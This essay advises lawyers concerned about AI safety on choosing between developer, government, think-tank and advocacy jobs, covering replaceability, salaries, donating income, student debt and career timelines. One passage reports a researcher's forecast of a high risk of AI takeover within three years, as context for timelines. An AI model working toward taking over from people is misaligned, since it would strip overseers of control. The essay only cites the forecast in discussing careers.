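80,000 Hours considers the replaceability argument weak. The argument is that taking a slightly harmful job at a developer makes no real difference, because so many people want to work there that someone else would do it. Although recruitment is imperfect, an offer is a reason to think that the successful candidate will do the work better than the next person would have, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of talented people, so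 an extra recruit probably increases the total work done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made a version of this argument with numbers. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser thought one more researcher would hardly speed up the field and might learn things useful for safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The reasoning also applies less well to lawyers than to researchers, because a legal team may have only a dozen members.

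In the invented example, the replaceability argument would reduce the developer job's harm from 2 points towards zero. The estimate already counts only the good a lawyer does beyond what the runner-up would do, so it seems consistent to count harm the same way. But the extra harm may not be small, because a lawyer who is better than the runner-up at drafting incident reports may also be better at clearing legal obstacles to the next training run.

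Employers choose the candidate who best meets their own needs, which may have little to do with safety. A developer's second choice might know SB 53 as well as a lawyer concerned about safety does, but see no reason to report a doubtful incident. The concerned lawyer would then make a difference because of motive. In an enforcement office, most applicants probably want to enforce the law, so a newcomer has to be more skilled or better informed than the others to make a large difference.

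The effect of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does next. If two safety-minded lawyers compete for one job at a developer, the one who loses may join an attorney general's office, in which case the winner's decision has helped staff both the developer and the regulator. If the loser instead returns to a law firm to work on mergers, only one of the two is working on AI safety.

### What the jobs pay

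Developers pay roughly twice as much as the other employers, before counting shares. In the following table, the figures for deputy attorneys general come from a July 2026 job listing by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Those for a lawyer who drafts financial regulations and bills come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Associate Attorney Financial Services, SG-28* (2026). LawAI advertised its research posts in spring 2026.

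| Post | Annual salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, regulatory counsel | $335,000–$385,000 | 8–12 years preferred |
| OpenAI, senior compliance counsel | $330,000–$366,000, plus equity | 10 years or more |
| DIGIT, assistant director for policy | $127,507–$160,911 | 10 years, including 3 in AI; a law degree counts for six |
| New York Department of Financial Services, associate attorney | $112,528–$138,203 | Civil service list or transfer |
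| California deputy attorney general | Starts at about $106,000, or about $160,000 for those with over six years' experience | Membership of the California bar |
| LawAI, research scholar | $100,000–$140,000 | Varies |
| LawAI, senior research scholar | $125,000–$175,000 | Varies |

The New York posts pay an extra $4,000 in and around New York City. The European Commission pays a junior administrator a basic salary of roughly €6,000 a month, subject to EU tax instead of national income tax. LawAI is a think tank, not a campaign group, but its salaries are probably closer than a developer's to what an advocate earns.

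Some of these jobs are less secure than they look. LawAI's posts last one year. DIGIT's assistant directors serve at the pleasure of the official who appoints them, so a new superintendent could replace them. The associate attorney has more protection, but the job is open only to people on the civil service list or eligible for a transfer, which excludes many lawyers in private practice.

### Taking the higher salary and donating the difference

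A lawyer in the middle of Anthropic's salary range would earn $360,000, and a senior scholar in the middle of LawAI's would earn $150,000. A company lawyer who lived on the think-tank salary could donate the $210,000 difference, enough to fund roughly one more senior scholar, with $60,000 for benefits and other costs. Shares could make the donation far larger, and Anthropic also offers to match some donations of equity.

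In the invented example, the developer job scores 3 points. Paying for an advocate whom nobody else would have funded could add 4, and the total of 7 would put the developer job first. If there were only a 50% chance of finding a suitable advocate, the expected gain would fall to 2 points, and the developer job would tie with government at 5.

This plan has several weaknesses. Donations can't easily increase enforcement, because a private donor can't simply pay for another deputy attorney general. They may not increase advocacy much either, if advocacy groups' main problem is finding good people. American donors can generally deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to organisations that mainly lobby, so $210,000 of salary would fund less legislative campaigning than research. A developer's lawyer would also have a serious conflict of interest if they paid for a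 lawsuit against their own employer.

The lawyer also has to keep giving. Someone who buys an expensive house in the first year may never make the donations that justified the job. Setting up an automatic monthly gift before the first pay cheque would help.

Being able to donate is most convincing as an extra reason to take an in-house job that already reduces risk. It is a poor reason to take a job negotiating for training data, because that work does immediate harm, while the benefit of the donation depends on other people using it well.

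### Student debt and public-interest work

For many young lawyers, the difficulty is managing on the lower salary. Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, studied an experiment at New York University's law school, which used a lottery to assign students one of two kinds of financial aid. One group took out loans for their tuition, and the school promised to repay the loans if they went into public-interest law. The school paid the other group's tuition at the start, but those students had to reimburse it if they chose other work.

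The two offers were worth the same amount, yet the students who began without loans were 36% to 45% more likely to take public-interest jobs. For example, if 25% of the students with loans had taken such jobs, about 34% to 36% of the other group would have done so. Students seem to have disliked being in debt even when someone else had promised to pay it off.

Students who learned the lottery result before enrolling were twice as likely to enrol if they won free tuition, so in those cohorts the offer may partly have attracted people who already wanted public-interest careers. The experiment also covered only one law school, long before anyone advertised jobs in frontier AI law. But it suggests that funders who want more safety lawyers should pay tuition at the start instead of promising to repay loans later.

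American graduates who already have federal loans can use Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining balance after 120 monthly payments made while working full-time for a government or a qualifying nonprofit. Jobs with New York State qualify, but jobs with developers don't, so payments made while working for a developer wouldn't count towards the 120.

### If the next three years are decisive

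In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If he is right, lawyers have much less reason to train for a better job later.

An advocate with no political experience could start now or, as 80,000 Hours suggests, first spend a year working for a legislator. If only the next three years matter, training takes a third of that time. In the invented example, it would be worthwhile only if it raised the difference between the advocate and the next-best candidate from 40% to more than 60%. If the next ten years all matter equally, training takes only a tenth of the time, and an increase to 45% would be enough.

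Short timelines also weaken the case for donating shares, since equity often takes about four years to vest fully. They strengthen the case for joining DIGIT before it makes its first decisions under the RAISE Act.

However, even a high risk may not materialize, and Christiano's forecast is unusually specific about something very hard to predict. A lawyer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the next three years are decisive should discount benefits that come only after that by about a third, not ignore them. Most skills that help in a long career, such as reading a test log or drafting a clear statute, are useful in the short term too.

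### Four lawyers

A law student who started in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029 and probably won't have a licence until late that year. On Christiano's timeline, almost all the student's contribution has to come before graduation. The student could spend one summer at an attorney general's office and another at an advocacy group, and use term time to comment on DIGIT's proposed rules, which anyone may do. On a longer timeline, the most valuable decision may be to choose a slightly less prestigious law school that leaves them with little debt. A first job in government would then be easier to afford, and the student could still move to a developer or an advocacy group later.

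The litigator with ten years' experience has a clearer advantage. Other applicants for Anthropic's regulatory job will probably have more compliance experience, but the California Department of Justice wants lawyers who can investigate companies and argue difficult cases at trial and on appeal. If the litigator's difference from the next-best candidate were 10% at the developer and 40% in government, the invented totals would be 1.0 for the developer, 6.5 for government and still 4.0 for advocacy. The department is the best choice unless the litigator would spend most of the time on student loans. A group that sues developers would be a good alternative if it has enough money to finish a long case.

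A senior agency lawyer, with perhaps fifteen years at the FTC or a financial regulator, knows how to write a rule that survives a court challenge. Few applicants for DIGIT's policy job are likely to have both this experience and three years in AI. With a difference of 50%, the government total would be 8.0. But if the office's leaders refused to bring difficult cases and the chance fell to 3%, the total would be 2.8, and advocacy would be better. LawAI may pay more than its usual range to people with over a decade in federal agencies, so this lawyer can try government first and leave if it goes badly, although the cooling-off rules would restrict contact with their old agency for a while.

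American developers badly need specialists in European regulation. OpenAI asks for "deep expertise" in the EU's AI Act, so the difference between such a specialist and the next-best candidate could be as large there as at the AI Office in Brussels. If the difference is 40% in both jobs, the invented totals are 7.0 for the developer and 6.5 for government, too close to decide anything. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is a reason to choose Brussels. Raising the stakes there from 150 to 200 would increase the government total to 8.5.

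Nationality and qualifications may decide where a lawyer can work anyway. The Commission normally recruits EU citizens, while OpenAI's job is in San Francisco and the company asks for an American law degree and a California law licence. New York's Department of Financial Services doesn't sponsor work visas. A British specialist with no American qualification might do best on LawAI's EU law track, which offers remote work or an office in Cambridge and sometimes involves advising governments at short notice.
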